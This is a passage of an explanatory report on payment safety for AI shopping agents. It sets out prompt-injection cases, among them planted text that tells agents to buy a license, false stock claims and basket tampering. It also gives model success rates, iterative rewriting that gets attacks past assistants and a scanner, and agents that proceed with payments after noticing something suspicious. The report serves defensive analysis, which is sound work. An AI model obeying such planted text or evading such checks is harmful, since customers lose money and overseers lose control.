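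Sewani takes the exact amount and payment link in the PayPal case as a sign that somebody intended to steal. That may be right, but someone testing whether agents would fall for the attack could have written the same text. Forcepoint also sells protection against these attacks. Neither case comes with evidence that an agent paid.

In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a campaign that is less likely to have been an experiment. Someone had built a network of fake software sites and pushed them up the search results. Hidden text on one site told visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 license to finish their task. Zscaler, another security company, tested 26 models in an agent that could make payments with no spending limit, using no real money. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

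The site also accepted cryptocurrency, and the wallet address it gave had received money. The amounts were larger than the site was asking for, so Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. Even a matching amount would not have shown that an agent had paid, because the same page also asked human developers for the payment.

Google and Forcepoint both searched for phrases typical of injected commands, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. A false statement that a rival's shoes are out of stock contains no such phrase and looks like ordinary dishonest advertising. These searches would therefore miss the attack that left no trace in the signed records, so how common it is on real shopping sites is unknown. Losses would also be hard to count, because customers who received shoes and a correct receipt would have no reason to complain.

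### Can anyone prevent it?

AP2's design assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. It accepts that a manipulated agent may pick a malicious product or make a poor decision, and relies on the constraints in the mandate to limit the damage. Google takes a similar view of its own products. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes prompt injection as a problem that can't be solved once and then left alone. Google also reports that it constantly tests Gemini internally to make it more robust, but this had not protected the Gemini models that Louck and colleagues tested. Google accepted their report of the wrong-account lookup as a bug of moderate severity and had not finished fixing it when their paper appeared.

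Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that some failures are unavoidable. In the shoe example, the €80 pair may really have sold out, or it may be in stock and the seller of the €115 pair may be lying. If the agent reads the same text in both cases and has no way to check it, it must behave the same way in both.

Call the probability that it believes the text *p*. When the text is a lie, the agent is fooled with probability *p*. When the text is true, it wrongly rejects it with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to one:

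*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If an agent cannot tell true statements from lies in the text it reads, and it believes 90% of them, it will accept 90% of the lies and reject 10% of the truths. Training it to be less trusting lowers the first error rate but raises the second by the same amount, so the two still add up to 100%.

The argument is sound, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable pairs always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents act more independently. Shopping may be one of the easier cases, since an agent can often confirm a claim about the €80 shoes by visiting the shop that sells them. Claims about durability or about which model replaces which are harder to verify.

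Some evidence suggests that checking helps. Opus 5 resisted partly by asking about availability. Zscaler also tested the 26 models in its study on a fake site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. No model mistook the fake site for the real one when the material it was given included the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 made that mistake in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

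A low attack success rate can rise when the attacker keeps rewriting the text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model repeatedly rewrite emails to get past an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original emails worked less than 1% of the time. With up to fifteen rewrites in each of three attempts, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Without further changes, the best of those emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The 1.2% for Opus 5 comes from a fixed set of texts, each tried once, so it does not show how often an attacker who kept rewriting would succeed.

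Partial resistance is still worth having. Suppose 10,000 agents read a false claim about the €80 shoes and the measured rates carry over. At 73.3%, about 7,330 customers would overpay by €35, roughly €257,000 in total. At 1.2%, about 120 customers would overpay a total of €4,200, and the attacker might not bother.

Clearer instructions from the user also help. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, an email thread contained a request the user had authorized and an unauthorized request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A shopper could similarly tell the agent to buy the cheapest pair that fits and to ask before buying any other. If the agent followed that rule, a false claim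 about stock would lead it to send a question to the customer's phone.

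## Does asking the customer to confirm catch a wrong payment?

A confirmation request on the customer's phone catches a wrong payment only if the screen shows what is wrong and the customer reads it. The screen can show the payee, the amount and the goods, but normally not a better offer that the agent passed over, because that offer is not part of the purchase.

### What the customer would see

Suppose again that the customer asked for running shoes for at most €120 and must approve the agent's finished order.

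If planted text makes the agent pick the €80 pair but send the payment to a different seller, the customer has a fair chance of catching it, because dynamic linking requires the bank to show the payee as well as the price. Customers who know the shop should notice the wrong name, but they may not if the agent chose a shop they had never heard of or if the two names are similar. Louck and colleagues gave the dishonest seller in their AP2 tests a lookalike identifier. On a marketplace, the screen may name only the marketplace, and Aviv and colleagues list a seller hidden this way as a threat.

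If the text instead adds €12 socks to the basket, the bank's request shows €92 and the correct shop. The customer doesn't know that the shoes cost €80, and €92 is well under the limit, so nothing looks wrong. AP2's trusted surface does better here because it lists the order, including the socks.

If false text leads the agent to choose the €115 pair, both screens are accurate, and neither mentions the €80 pair.

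A check earlier in the task could reveal the agent's mistake. In the shopping task of *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people looked for errors at each checkpoint as an agent searched for an item, scrolled through the results for the cheapest offer and put it in the basket. Someone who can see the search results can spot a cheaper offer, but has to repeat part of the shopping.

### Why the agent must not write the summary

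If a misled agent wrote the confirmation screen, it could describe an €80 pair from the right shop while the payment went to another seller. In AP2's human-present flow, the trusted surface can instead check the shop's signature on the order and display that order directly. Because the agent assembles the mandates, the trusted surface should sign only those whose hash matches the order it displayed. The shop still chooses what to call its products, though.

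When the customer approves only conditions in advance, no signed order exists yet, so the trusted surface has to show limits that the agent proposed. It can show them accurately and still mislead the customer, as with the $80 ceiling in the camera test.

Security analyses differ in how much they assume about the screen. Aviv and colleagues assume only that the trusted surface does not run on a language model, and they list several ways a deployment could still fail to display a mandate faithfully. The summary on the screen may differ from the fields the customer signs, or a decoy screen may collect the approval while the customer's signature goes onto another mandate. A tool may also show a prompt that imitates AP2's consent screen but records no consent. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* trusts a wallet or similar component only for the terms it explicitly authenticates. On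 that view, the customer's signature protects the €115 price and the payee but gives no assurance about how the agent chose them.

AP2's specification treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but the signatures show only what the customer's key signed. In a dispute, a bank would need separate assurance, such as an audit of the screen's software, that the customer saw the same thing.

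An accurate screen can also fail if the agent persuades the customer in the chat to disregard what it shows. *Are You Sure?* (2026) calls this agent-mediated deception, where an attacker compromises an agent and exploits the user's trust in it, and studied how susceptible 303 participants were to it. People rarely notice such deception, according to the research review in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). A payment screen should therefore appear outside the conversation, without the agent's commentary.

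### Do people read what they approve?

Concern about careless approval long predates AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. A 2013 study found that the effect of a security warning depends strongly on its design. These results apply only partly to payments. A price means more to most people than a list of app permissions, but a bank's approval request looks the same every time, which encourages people to approve out of habit.

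The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

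Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a dangerous command.

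The decline with repetition probably applies to payments better than the 13.6% does. Few customers will approve 50 purchases in one sitting, and most can judge a shoe price more easily than a programmer can judge a long command. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests people consider larger, less frequent decisions more carefully. A purchase is probably more like a plan than a command. However, users may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found an error.

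*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied a situation closer to shopping. It analyzed the decisions of 113 Americans who did not work in software as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for. Two of these were purchases, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass, and the prompt stated the proposed action and the amount.

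Among the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 35% approved the insurance and 32% the lounge pass. Asking therefore stopped about two-thirds of the unwanted purchases. These participants also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they were not refusing everything.

Another group set standing rules first, and 31 of its 35 members told the assistant to ask before spending money. When it asked, 61% approved the insurance and 61% approved the lounge pass. This comparison is less reliable, because Yan assigned some of that group after the initial randomization and only people who had chosen "ask" saw the prompts. Still, it suggests that people who want to be asked are not especially strict about what they approve.

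No real money was at stake, which may have made Yan's participants more generous. But an unrequested lounge pass is easier to catch than shoes chosen because of misleading information, because people know they did not ask for the pass.

Better confirmation prompts can help. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests would have broken the user's original instructions, sometimes in a way that only the agent's earlier steps revealed. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

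| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

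Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them well had an uncertain further effect, with an interval from a reduction of about 20 percentage points in harmful approvals to an increase of about four. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the last two screens did equally badly, each with 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

A bank's approval request is closest to the second screen, because it shows the exact amount and payee but not the customer's instruction. Adding "You asked for running shoes for at most €120" would help the customer notice the socks. It would not help with the €115 pair, which fits the instruction. Real customers may also do worse than these volunteers, who knew that their task was to review requests and saw harmful ones half the time.

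### Asking only about the dearer pair

Louck and colleagues designed a rule for cases where the agent is misled into choosing a product. A program outside the language model compares the order with the cheapest product in the catalog that meets the customer's stated requirements. If the agent has picked a more expensive one and the customer hasn't named a budget, the program asks the customer to confirm. If the customer has named a budget, the purchase goes ahead without confirmation, because the rule treats the budget as permission to spend up to that amount.

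In the test, the rule exposed all 68 orders in which false text had led the agent to a more expensive product. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate has a lower bound of 94.6%. This result follows almost directly from the test's design, since all of these attacks aimed to sell a more expensive product.

To measure unnecessary interruptions, the researchers used 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right answer. The rule interrupted all 16 that named no budget and none of the 8 that did. These requests were the hardest cases for the rule, so an ordinary customer who is happy with the cheapest match would see far fewer interruptions.

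Louck and colleagues conclude that a stated budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection, but this does not follow from the rule as they define it. Under that rule, the €115 pair goes through without a prompt if the customer says "at most €120", while a customer who asks only for "running shoes" gets a prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, a generous budget leads to a prompt, which contradicts the definition. A budget of €85 would stop the €115 pair, but only because it is tight.

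"At most €120" can mean either that the customer will pay €120 or that they will refuse to pay more. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on fraudulent websites and found that some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees or payments to private individuals, while others treated the same request as a limit. Agents that had noticed something suspicious were not clearly more or less likely to go ahead when the user had stated a budget.

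A safer rule would treat €120 only as a ceiling and still require confirmation whenever a cheaper match exists. It would catch the €115 pair, but would presumably have interrupted all 24 legitimate requests. Customers who don't mind paying more could turn off this confirmation on the trusted surface, where the agent can't change the setting.

To catch a wrong payment, the prompt also has to get the customer to refuse it. If people approved these orders at the rates in Hossain and colleagues' study, between 16 and 37 of the 68 would still go through. The range is only illustrative, but it shows how much depends on the wording. "Approve €115?" gives the customer little information, but adding the €80 pair would let them make the comparison they had asked the agent to make. The defense can show that pair because it records each listing when the agent first sees it.

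Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't catch a seller who promotes a poor product at the cheapest price or bundles an unwanted accessory into a single listing. A working shop would also need a way to decide which products match a request. If a language model decides, the false claim that misled the agent might fool that model too.

### How often to ask

A payment service could require confirmation for every payment, for payments above a set amount, or for the first payment to a new payee. The table applies each method, and the rule from Louck and colleagues, to the three wrong orders. The €100 threshold is an example.

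| When the customer must confirm | €80 sent to the wrong seller | €12 socks added | €115 pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | Prompt names the wrong seller | Prompt shows €92, and the socks if it lists items | Prompt looks normal |
| Payments above €100 | No prompt | No prompt at €92 | Prompt looks normal |
| First payment to a new payee | Prompt names the wrong seller | No prompt if the shop is familiar | Prompt only if the seller is new, and it looks normal |
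| Dearer match with no budget | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt, because the customer named a budget |

Confirming every payment catches the most, but it also produces the most prompts, and the Claude Code experiment suggests that attention falls as prompts accumulate. Asking for confirmation only above a set amount saves the customer's attention for the largest losses, but an attacker who guesses that amount can stay below it.

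Asking the customer to confirm new payees is effective against diverted payments. How often the customer has to confirm depends on how they use the agent. Someone who reorders groceries from the same two shops will rarely see a prompt, while an agent that searches widely for the best price will often choose an unfamiliar shop and have to ask.

Whichever condition a service chooses, ordinary code, not the agent, should decide when to ask. In *ScamWorld*, agents that had raised a concern still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 episodes involving payments (23%), compared with 3 of 360 when the request was for credentials, card details or access to a wallet. They also proceeded more often after noticing an added fee or a private payee than after noticing a suspicious web address, so an agent's caution is weakest where a payment service most needs it. Chrome for Developers (2026) lists user confirmation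 among the deterministic safeguards for agents, meaning those that work the same way every time, but the customer's response to the prompt can vary.

A refusal should also apply to more than one order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who turned down several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. A shopping agent might likewise respond to a "no" on the €115 shoes by proposing the same pair from another seller. The trusted surface could prompt the customer for a reason, such as "too expensive" or "wrong shop", and apply it as a condition on the agent's next attempt.

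The main objection to these confirmations is that people use agents to avoid being interrupted. Confirming takes little time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each of their 18 decisions, and even at 33 seconds each, 30 purchases a month would take less than 17 minutes. The bigger problem is that the customer has to be available. An agent watching for a price drop may find it at four in the morning, and a limited-edition shoe may sell out before the customer wakes up. Human-not-present payments exist for these cases, and requiring a confirmation would defeat their purpose.

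*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same conflict between fatigue and security in other kinds of agents. Permanent approval means fewer prompts, but it extends what the agent may do in a way that is easy to miss. Some agents instead ask the user to approve a whole plan, and an open mandate works similarly for payments. The customer makes one decision while they are attentive, but doesn't get to see the final seller and price.

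Confirmation still makes sense when the customer can wait, because it meets the legal requirement for strong customer authentication and can expose a diverted payment that the agent missed. Supervision also has some experimental support. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs when they supervised an agent, but they sometimes focused so narrowly on the agent that they noticed less of the rest of the page.

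Most of the convenience of a shopping agent comes from the search, so a customer who only has to approve one finished order keeps nearly all of it. Confirmation is less convenient when it is meant to catch a misled choice, because a customer who had to check for cheaper shoes would be repeating the work they delegated. A prompt that names the cheaper match avoids most of that work, so it seems worth interrupting the customer even when the order is within budget. If the customer is asleep, the agent can hold the €115 order until morning, though the shoes may sell out.

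## Which spending limits hold when an agent is misled?

The customer may approve the €115 order, or may be asleep and unable to refuse it. Spending limits don't depend on the customer's attention, so they determine how much a misled agent can spend when nobody is watching.

### Who has to enforce a limit

When a customer types "at most €120" into the chat, only the language model applies the limit. Text that can change which shoes the model picks can also change how it treats the budget. That happened in the camera test by Aviv and colleagues, where $50 became $80. A limit protects the customer only if something other than the model enforces it, such as the bank, the card network, the wallet, or program code that the model cannot alter.

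AP2 applies this principle through the constraints in its mandates. These constraints work only if somebody has written a useful limit into the mandate and the firm checking it can see the information it needs. A wallet can enforce a maximum amount but not a shoe size, because it normally doesn't see the order.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | Bank, card network or wallet | Make many payments just under the cap |
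| Cumulative budget | Whoever keeps the running total | Spend the whole budget badly |
| List of permitted payees | Bank, card network or wallet | Overpay a shop on the list, or buy the wrong item there |
| Single-use credential | The firm that issued it | Make one bad payment, or more if it can get new credentials |
| Prepaid balance | The firm that holds the money | Spend the balance, or more if it refills automatically |

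A per-payment cap is the easiest limit to enforce because the bank can check each payment without looking at earlier ones. A cumulative budget requires a complete record of earlier payments.

Single-use credentials mainly protect against theft, because a criminal who copies one after the purchase can't use it again. They offer less protection against a misled agent. If the wallet issues a new credential whenever the agent presents a valid order, the agent can make any number of payments.

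A prepaid balance is the simplest spending limit, because the firm cannot pay out money that the customer never put in. The Reserve Bank of India's *Amendment to Framework for Facilitating Small Value Digital Payments in Offline Mode* lets customers of UPI Lite, a service for small payments, spend up to ₹1,000 at a time from a balance of up to ₹5,000. This caps the balance at any one moment but not the total spent over time, so a customer who turned on automatic top-ups for an agent would lose most of the benefit.

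### The worst case in numbers

Suppose that the bank caps each of the agent's payments at €120 and allows five a day, and that the customer checks the account after a week. The most that can leave the account is the cap times the number of payments a day times the number of days:

€120 × 5 × 7 = €4,200

The customer's exposure is €4,200, which is 35 times the €120 they may think of as the limit. Without a limit on the number of payments, the €120 cap on each payment does not limit total spending. An agent that made 100 payments in an hour could spend €12,000.

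If one party counts every payment, a cumulative budget of €120 limits the exposure to €120, however many payments the agent attempts and however long the customer takes to notice. But if the customer lets the agent pay from two wallets that keep separate totals, the agent can spend €120 through the first and another €120 through the second, which has no record of the first payment. The exposure is then €240. With *k* separate records and a budget *B*, the exposure is *k* × *B*, even though every wallet has enforced the budget correctly.

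A single wallet can also exceed its limit if two requests arrive together and it checks both before updating the total spent. To prevent this, the wallet has to reserve the money before it approves each payment and release it if the payment fails.

| Limit in force | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €120 per payment, five payments a day, seven days | 120 × 5 × 7 | €4,200 exposed |
| €120 in total, one record | 120 | €120 exposed |
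| €120 in total, two records that are not shared | 2 × 120 | €240 exposed |
| Any of these, but the agent buys the €115 pair where the €80 pair would do | 115 − 80 | €35 overspent |

The first three rows show the most that could be spent, and the customer may lose less if the goods arrive and the shop accepts returns. The last row shows an actual overspend that stays within every limit. The price is below €120, a single payment does not exceed the budget, the shop may well be on the list, and a single-use credential works as intended.

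The slack in a limit is the difference between the limit and what the purchase should have cost. If the cap is €120 and a suitable pair costs €80, a seller who misleads the agent can overcharge by up to €40. An €85 cap would reduce this to €5, but it would also stop the agent from buying if the cheapest suitable pair went up to €90, which the customer might have been happy to pay.

A budget close to normal spending protects against small, repeated overcharging better than a cap on each payment. Suppose a weekly grocery order should cost €80. With a €120 cap on each payment, a misled agent could overspend by €160 over four weeks without breaking the limit. If the customer also sets a four-week budget of €350, the orders should cost €320 in total, so the agent can overspend by only €30 if all four go through. If it overspends by more, an order fails, which the customer would probably notice.

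### Two purchases under one permission

An open mandate in AP2 has a similar counting problem, because a misled agent could try to use it to pay for both pairs of shoes.

AP2 covers this case under the heading "Double Spend". The part of the shopping agent that runs on a language model must wait for a receipt rejecting the first order before it signs another. The developer must protect those receipts from tampering by the model, since a misled model could otherwise invent a rejection and try again. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may, but are not required to, reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment tokens they have already issued.

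A wallet could therefore follow the specification and still release money for both pairs. The customer has real protection if the agent's developer uses ordinary code to inspect each closed mandate before signing and to keep a count, but that protection depends on the developer.

Aviv and colleagues use a stricter rule in their security analysis. Each closed mandate may lead to only one payment. An open mandate may cover several purchases only if its conditions on repeated use and total budget allow it, and verifiers must reject any payment that would push the running totals past those limits. The specification would need roughly this rule to make €120 a dependable ceiling.

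They also expect each verifier to do its own checks rather than rely on another party's word. That is sensible for a signature, which anyone with the document and the right key can check. But the mandate doesn't contain a running total, so two wallets that count separately and never compare records produce the €240 result. The customer can avoid this by permitting only one payment method, held in one wallet, so that the same firm sees every payment. Otherwise the wallets need a shared record, which AP2 does not require.

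### Constraints that nobody fills in

AP2's limits work only if somebody sets them. Version 0.2 includes two sample shopping agents. Louck and colleagues attacked the one for purchases with the customer present, which leaves its constraints empty. In AP2's own software tests, an empty list counts as having no violations, so a payment of any size to any payee would pass that check. The customer still has to approve the finished order, which reduces the risk, but if a developer copied this code and a customer approved without reading, no constraint would stop a bad payment.

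The other sample agent, which makes purchases when the customer is absent, does set a list of permitted payees and an amount range. To estimate what these limits would prevent, the researchers ran AP2's own checking code on wrong purchases that 27 models had made after reading false claims.

| What the false text achieved | Cases | Result of AP2's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another seller | 634 | Payee list rejected all |
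| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Ceiling at the requested price rejected all |
| Extra item added, with the total unchanged | 597 | Ceiling accepted all |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | Tight ceiling rejected all, generous budget did not |

The payee list is the most robust of these limits because it does not depend on choosing the right amount. An attacker who is not on the list gets nothing, whatever the budget. But the customer has to know the acceptable shops in advance, and an agent that searches widely may find a better one that isn't listed.

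The result for raised prices depends heavily on the ceiling. The test raised prices by 15%, which would take the €80 shoes to €92, well under a €120 limit. The test also applied the limits to purchases that the models had already made, and did not run the second sample agent under attack. It shows that the checks work when somebody has set tight values, but not how often an agent that drafts its own constraints would do so.

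### Matching the payment to the customer and the listing

An amount limit cannot detect an extra item that leaves the total unchanged, but a program with a copy of the listing can. Louck and colleagues built such checks as ordinary code that runs beside the agent. The checks bind each payment to facts established earlier, which are the customer who is signed in and what the shop displayed.

The first check stops a misled agent from fetching another customer's payment details. The agent now passes the wallet only a session identifier instead of naming an account. The wallet identifies the customer from the login and returns a single-use token without revealing the account to the agent or the merchant. The token is valid for five minutes, for one order at one merchant.

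The token also protects against a dishonest shop that tries to reuse it or attach it to a different order, which an ordinary access check at the wallet does not do.

The researchers checked this design by exhaustive search rather than by a series of attacks. They described the exchange formally, with three users, two sessions and three merchants, one of them controlled by the attacker. A program called a model checker went through every possible sequence of events and found none in which the rules failed. This is strong evidence that the design is sound, at least at that scale. The proof assumes an honest wallet and processor and reliable signatures, and it cannot rule out mistakes by a firm that implements the design. Wallets and payment processors would have to change their systems, and merchants that had not yet switched would still be exposed.

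The second set of checks compares the basket with the listing. When the agent first sees a product, the program saves its identifier, unit price and currency. It later refuses an order in any of these cases:

- an item was not in the listing;
- a price or currency has changed;
- the quantity is more than the customer asked for;
- the total does not equal the sum of the items;
- the payment goes to a seller other than the one that displayed the product.

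Shipping and tax can pass as separate lines if the listing or the customer's request covered them. The program also rejects a second signed basket under the same approval, which closes the gap in AP2's rule on double spending.

These checks rejected all seven kinds of altered basket in the study, and each took a small fraction of a millisecond. The researchers report no false positives. The program refused none of the 68 baskets that matched their listings, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 5.3%. They also argue that comparing numbers does not produce false alarms, which is probably too optimistic for a real shop. The program would refuse an order if an honest shop changed a price between the agent's first visit and the checkout.

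These checks cannot detect an attack in which a false claim leads the agent to choose a more expensive product. All 68 baskets came from successful attacks of this kind, and the checks accepted every one because each contained a real product at its displayed price. The €115 shoes would pass for the same reason. The price comparison that asks the customer about a cheaper match can expose this attack, but it relies on the customer to refuse.

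Rewording an attack does not help against these checks, because they never interpret the shop's text. An attacker who knows how the checks work would switch from altering the basket to misleading the agent about what to choose. A scanner that looks for suspicious wording held up much less well in tests. After two language models rewrote the attacks using the scanner's verdicts, 79% of the instructions to alter a basket got past it, as did 17% of the instructions to look up another account. The scanner also wrongly blocked 6 of 50 harmless texts chosen to be difficult. A payment service could use a scanner as an extra warning, but it should not let a basket through just because the scanner found nothing.

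### Variable recurring payments in the UK

Banks already enforce limits on some customer transfers. With a variable recurring payment (VRP), the customer authenticates once and gives a licensed payment initiation provider standing permission to start later transfers of varying amounts. Open Banking Limited maintains the UK's technical standards for these payments. Under its *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, the provider must keep each payment within the limits the customer agreed to, and the bank must not carry out any that exceed them.

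The bank can enforce spending limits well because it holds the money, sees every payment under the permission and takes no instructions from the agent's language model. One permission can cap each payment as well as the total per day, week, fortnight, month, half-year and year. The provider may suggest amounts but must let the customer change them. Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent* gives developers an example with limits of £250 per payment and £1,000 per period, payable to one named merchant. With only the £250 limit, an agent making five payments a day could spend £8,750 in a week.

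The amount a misled agent can spend also depends on how the bank counts payments towards the limit. A calendar-month limit resets on the first, so an agent with a £1,000 limit could spend £1,000 on the last day of one month and another £1,000 the next morning. Open Banking reduces the first month's allowance when a permission starts partway through the month, so a permission for £31 a month that begins on 15 October allows £17 in October. Payments that the bank rejects do not count towards the limit, but refunds do not restore the allowance, so a customer who returns a pair of £115 shoes has still used £115 of the limit.

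The larger gap is that banks apply spending limits to each permission separately. A customer may give any number of permissions, even to pay the same merchant, and Open Banking's *Domestic VRP consents* requires banks to allow several on one account. Each permission usually names a fixed payee, which prevents a misled agent from sending the money elsewhere. But an agent that shops at ten stores would need ten permissions, and with a £120 budget for each, the total exposure would be £1,200. The agent cannot increase this by itself, because the customer has to authenticate every new permission. In another form of permission, the provider names the payee with each payment, but it must then handle customer authentication itself and have a contract with the bank.

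So far, these limits are of little use to shopping agents. The largest UK banks are required to offer free VRPs only for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts, which excludes online purchases. A commercial scheme, the UK Payments Initiative, launched on 2 June 2026. It allows businesses to collect payments only within limits the consumer has set on the payee, amount and duration (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Its first uses are payments to government bodies, utilities, charities and financial services providers (The Paypers, 2026). The regulators' statement on the scheme's pricing, published by the FCA, classes this first wave as "lower risk".

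The UK's commercial variable recurring payments (cVRP) scheme will take longer to extend to online shopping than many in the industry had hoped, according to Payment Expert's *Exploring the UK's cVRP moment* (2026). The FCA's *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative* presents the scheme as a way to pay for recurring goods and services. GoCardless, a payments company taking part in the scheme, describes it as ideally placed to become the foundation of commerce by AI agents, but this is the company's ambition, stated in an announcement carried by FF News. The Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* proposes a right of access that would make it easier for providers to set up such payments. It does not propose a power to make banks join a commercial scheme, however, and an agent needs most banks to take part before it can rely on one.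 For now, an agent might be able to pay a customer's gas bill under limits enforced by the bank, but it could not use the scheme to buy shoes online.

### Delegated and reserved payments in India

India's instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), has two features with limits that could apply to agents. The first, UPI Circle, lets an account holder delegate payments to somebody else. With partial delegation, the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. With full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone, up to ₹5,000 each and ₹15,000 a month (about $53 and $158 at the September 2026 exchange rate). The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, gives these limits in *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024).

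The delegate can now be a device or a piece of software. According to Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's note on the rules, the same two limits apply, and a new delegate can spend at most ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours. The account holder's app must clearly show the device or software before linking it. The two devices must also be physically close during linking, which seems to suit a device in the home better than an agent in a data center.

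These limits combine a cap on each payment with a monthly budget. At five payments a day for a week, the ₹5,000 cap alone would allow ₹175,000. The monthly limit reduces this to ₹15,000, and the first-day limit gives the customer some time to notice early problems. But NPCI applies the monthly limit to each delegation, and one account holder may have five delegates, so the combined exposure could reach ₹75,000 a month. Outlook Money reports that a full delegation in the BHIM payment app can remain active for up to five years. Because the limit resets each month, one delegation could allow ₹900,000 over that period.

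The second feature, Reserve Pay, blocks an amount in the customer's account so that a merchant can take several payments from it. The merchant can keep collecting until the reserved amount runs out or 90 days have passed, according to *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* by Pine Labs, which provides payment services to merchants. PaymentsJournal reports that many banks limit the amount to ₹10,000, or about $105. The reserve works much like a prepaid balance, so the agent cannot put more money at risk by making more payments. Pine Labs lists nine merchant categories that can use Reserve Pay, including supermarkets, pharmacies and taxis. Department stores are also on the list, but shoe shops, which have their own category, are not.

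NPCI intended to build on both features. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 September, said that a Unified Agent Protocol would probably appear the following week. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) said that small, frequent purchases such as groceries were likely to come first, and that the limits on reserved amounts might change for agents. On 11 September, Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that NPCI had paused the protocol to work on user protection, governance and liabilities when agents go wrong. The existing caps would keep early losses small, but if NPCI raised them to make agents more useful, the largest possible loss would rise in proportion.

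Some agents can already pay over UPI through a private service. In June, Pine Labs launched a protocol called P3P. The customer authorizes once, and the agent then chooses and pays without further authentication, according to *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). The first platform to use it was Gullak, which sells digital gold and lets customers set an agent to buy at a target price. Gold is unusually well suited to spending limits because the payee is known in advance, every gram is equivalent, and the customer can state the right price as a number. A misled agent therefore has little room to choose badly within its limits, whereas an agent buying running shoes has to choose the shop, the model and the price.

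## How quickly can an agent's permission be withdrawn?

A budget limits how much a misled agent can spend, but only withdrawing its permission stops it from spending what is left. Suppose that on Monday a customer approves an open mandate to buy running shoes for up to €120 within seven days, then decides against it on Tuesday. No single firm can revoke everything the agent may hold by then.

| What the customer wants to stop | Who can stop it | How quickly |
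|---|---|---|
| The agent's login to a shop, wallet or bank | The service it logs in to, or the agent's provider | At the next request if the service checks each one, otherwise when the session ends |
| A payment token | The wallet or card network that issued it | At the next payment |
| A signed mandate not yet used | The agent's provider, or a firm that has to accept the mandate | At the next purchase if that firm knows about the withdrawal, otherwise when the mandate expires |
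| A payment already sent | The customer's bank, often only if others agree | Within seconds for an instant transfer, or not at all |

Ending the agent's login does not cancel its mandate. Under AP2, the agent stores the mandate and signs orders with its own key, so while it keeps running it can still use the mandate at any permitted shop that doesn't require a login. A payment token is easier to stop because the card network sees every payment made with it and can refuse the next one without blocking the customer's own card.

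### Expiry and status checks

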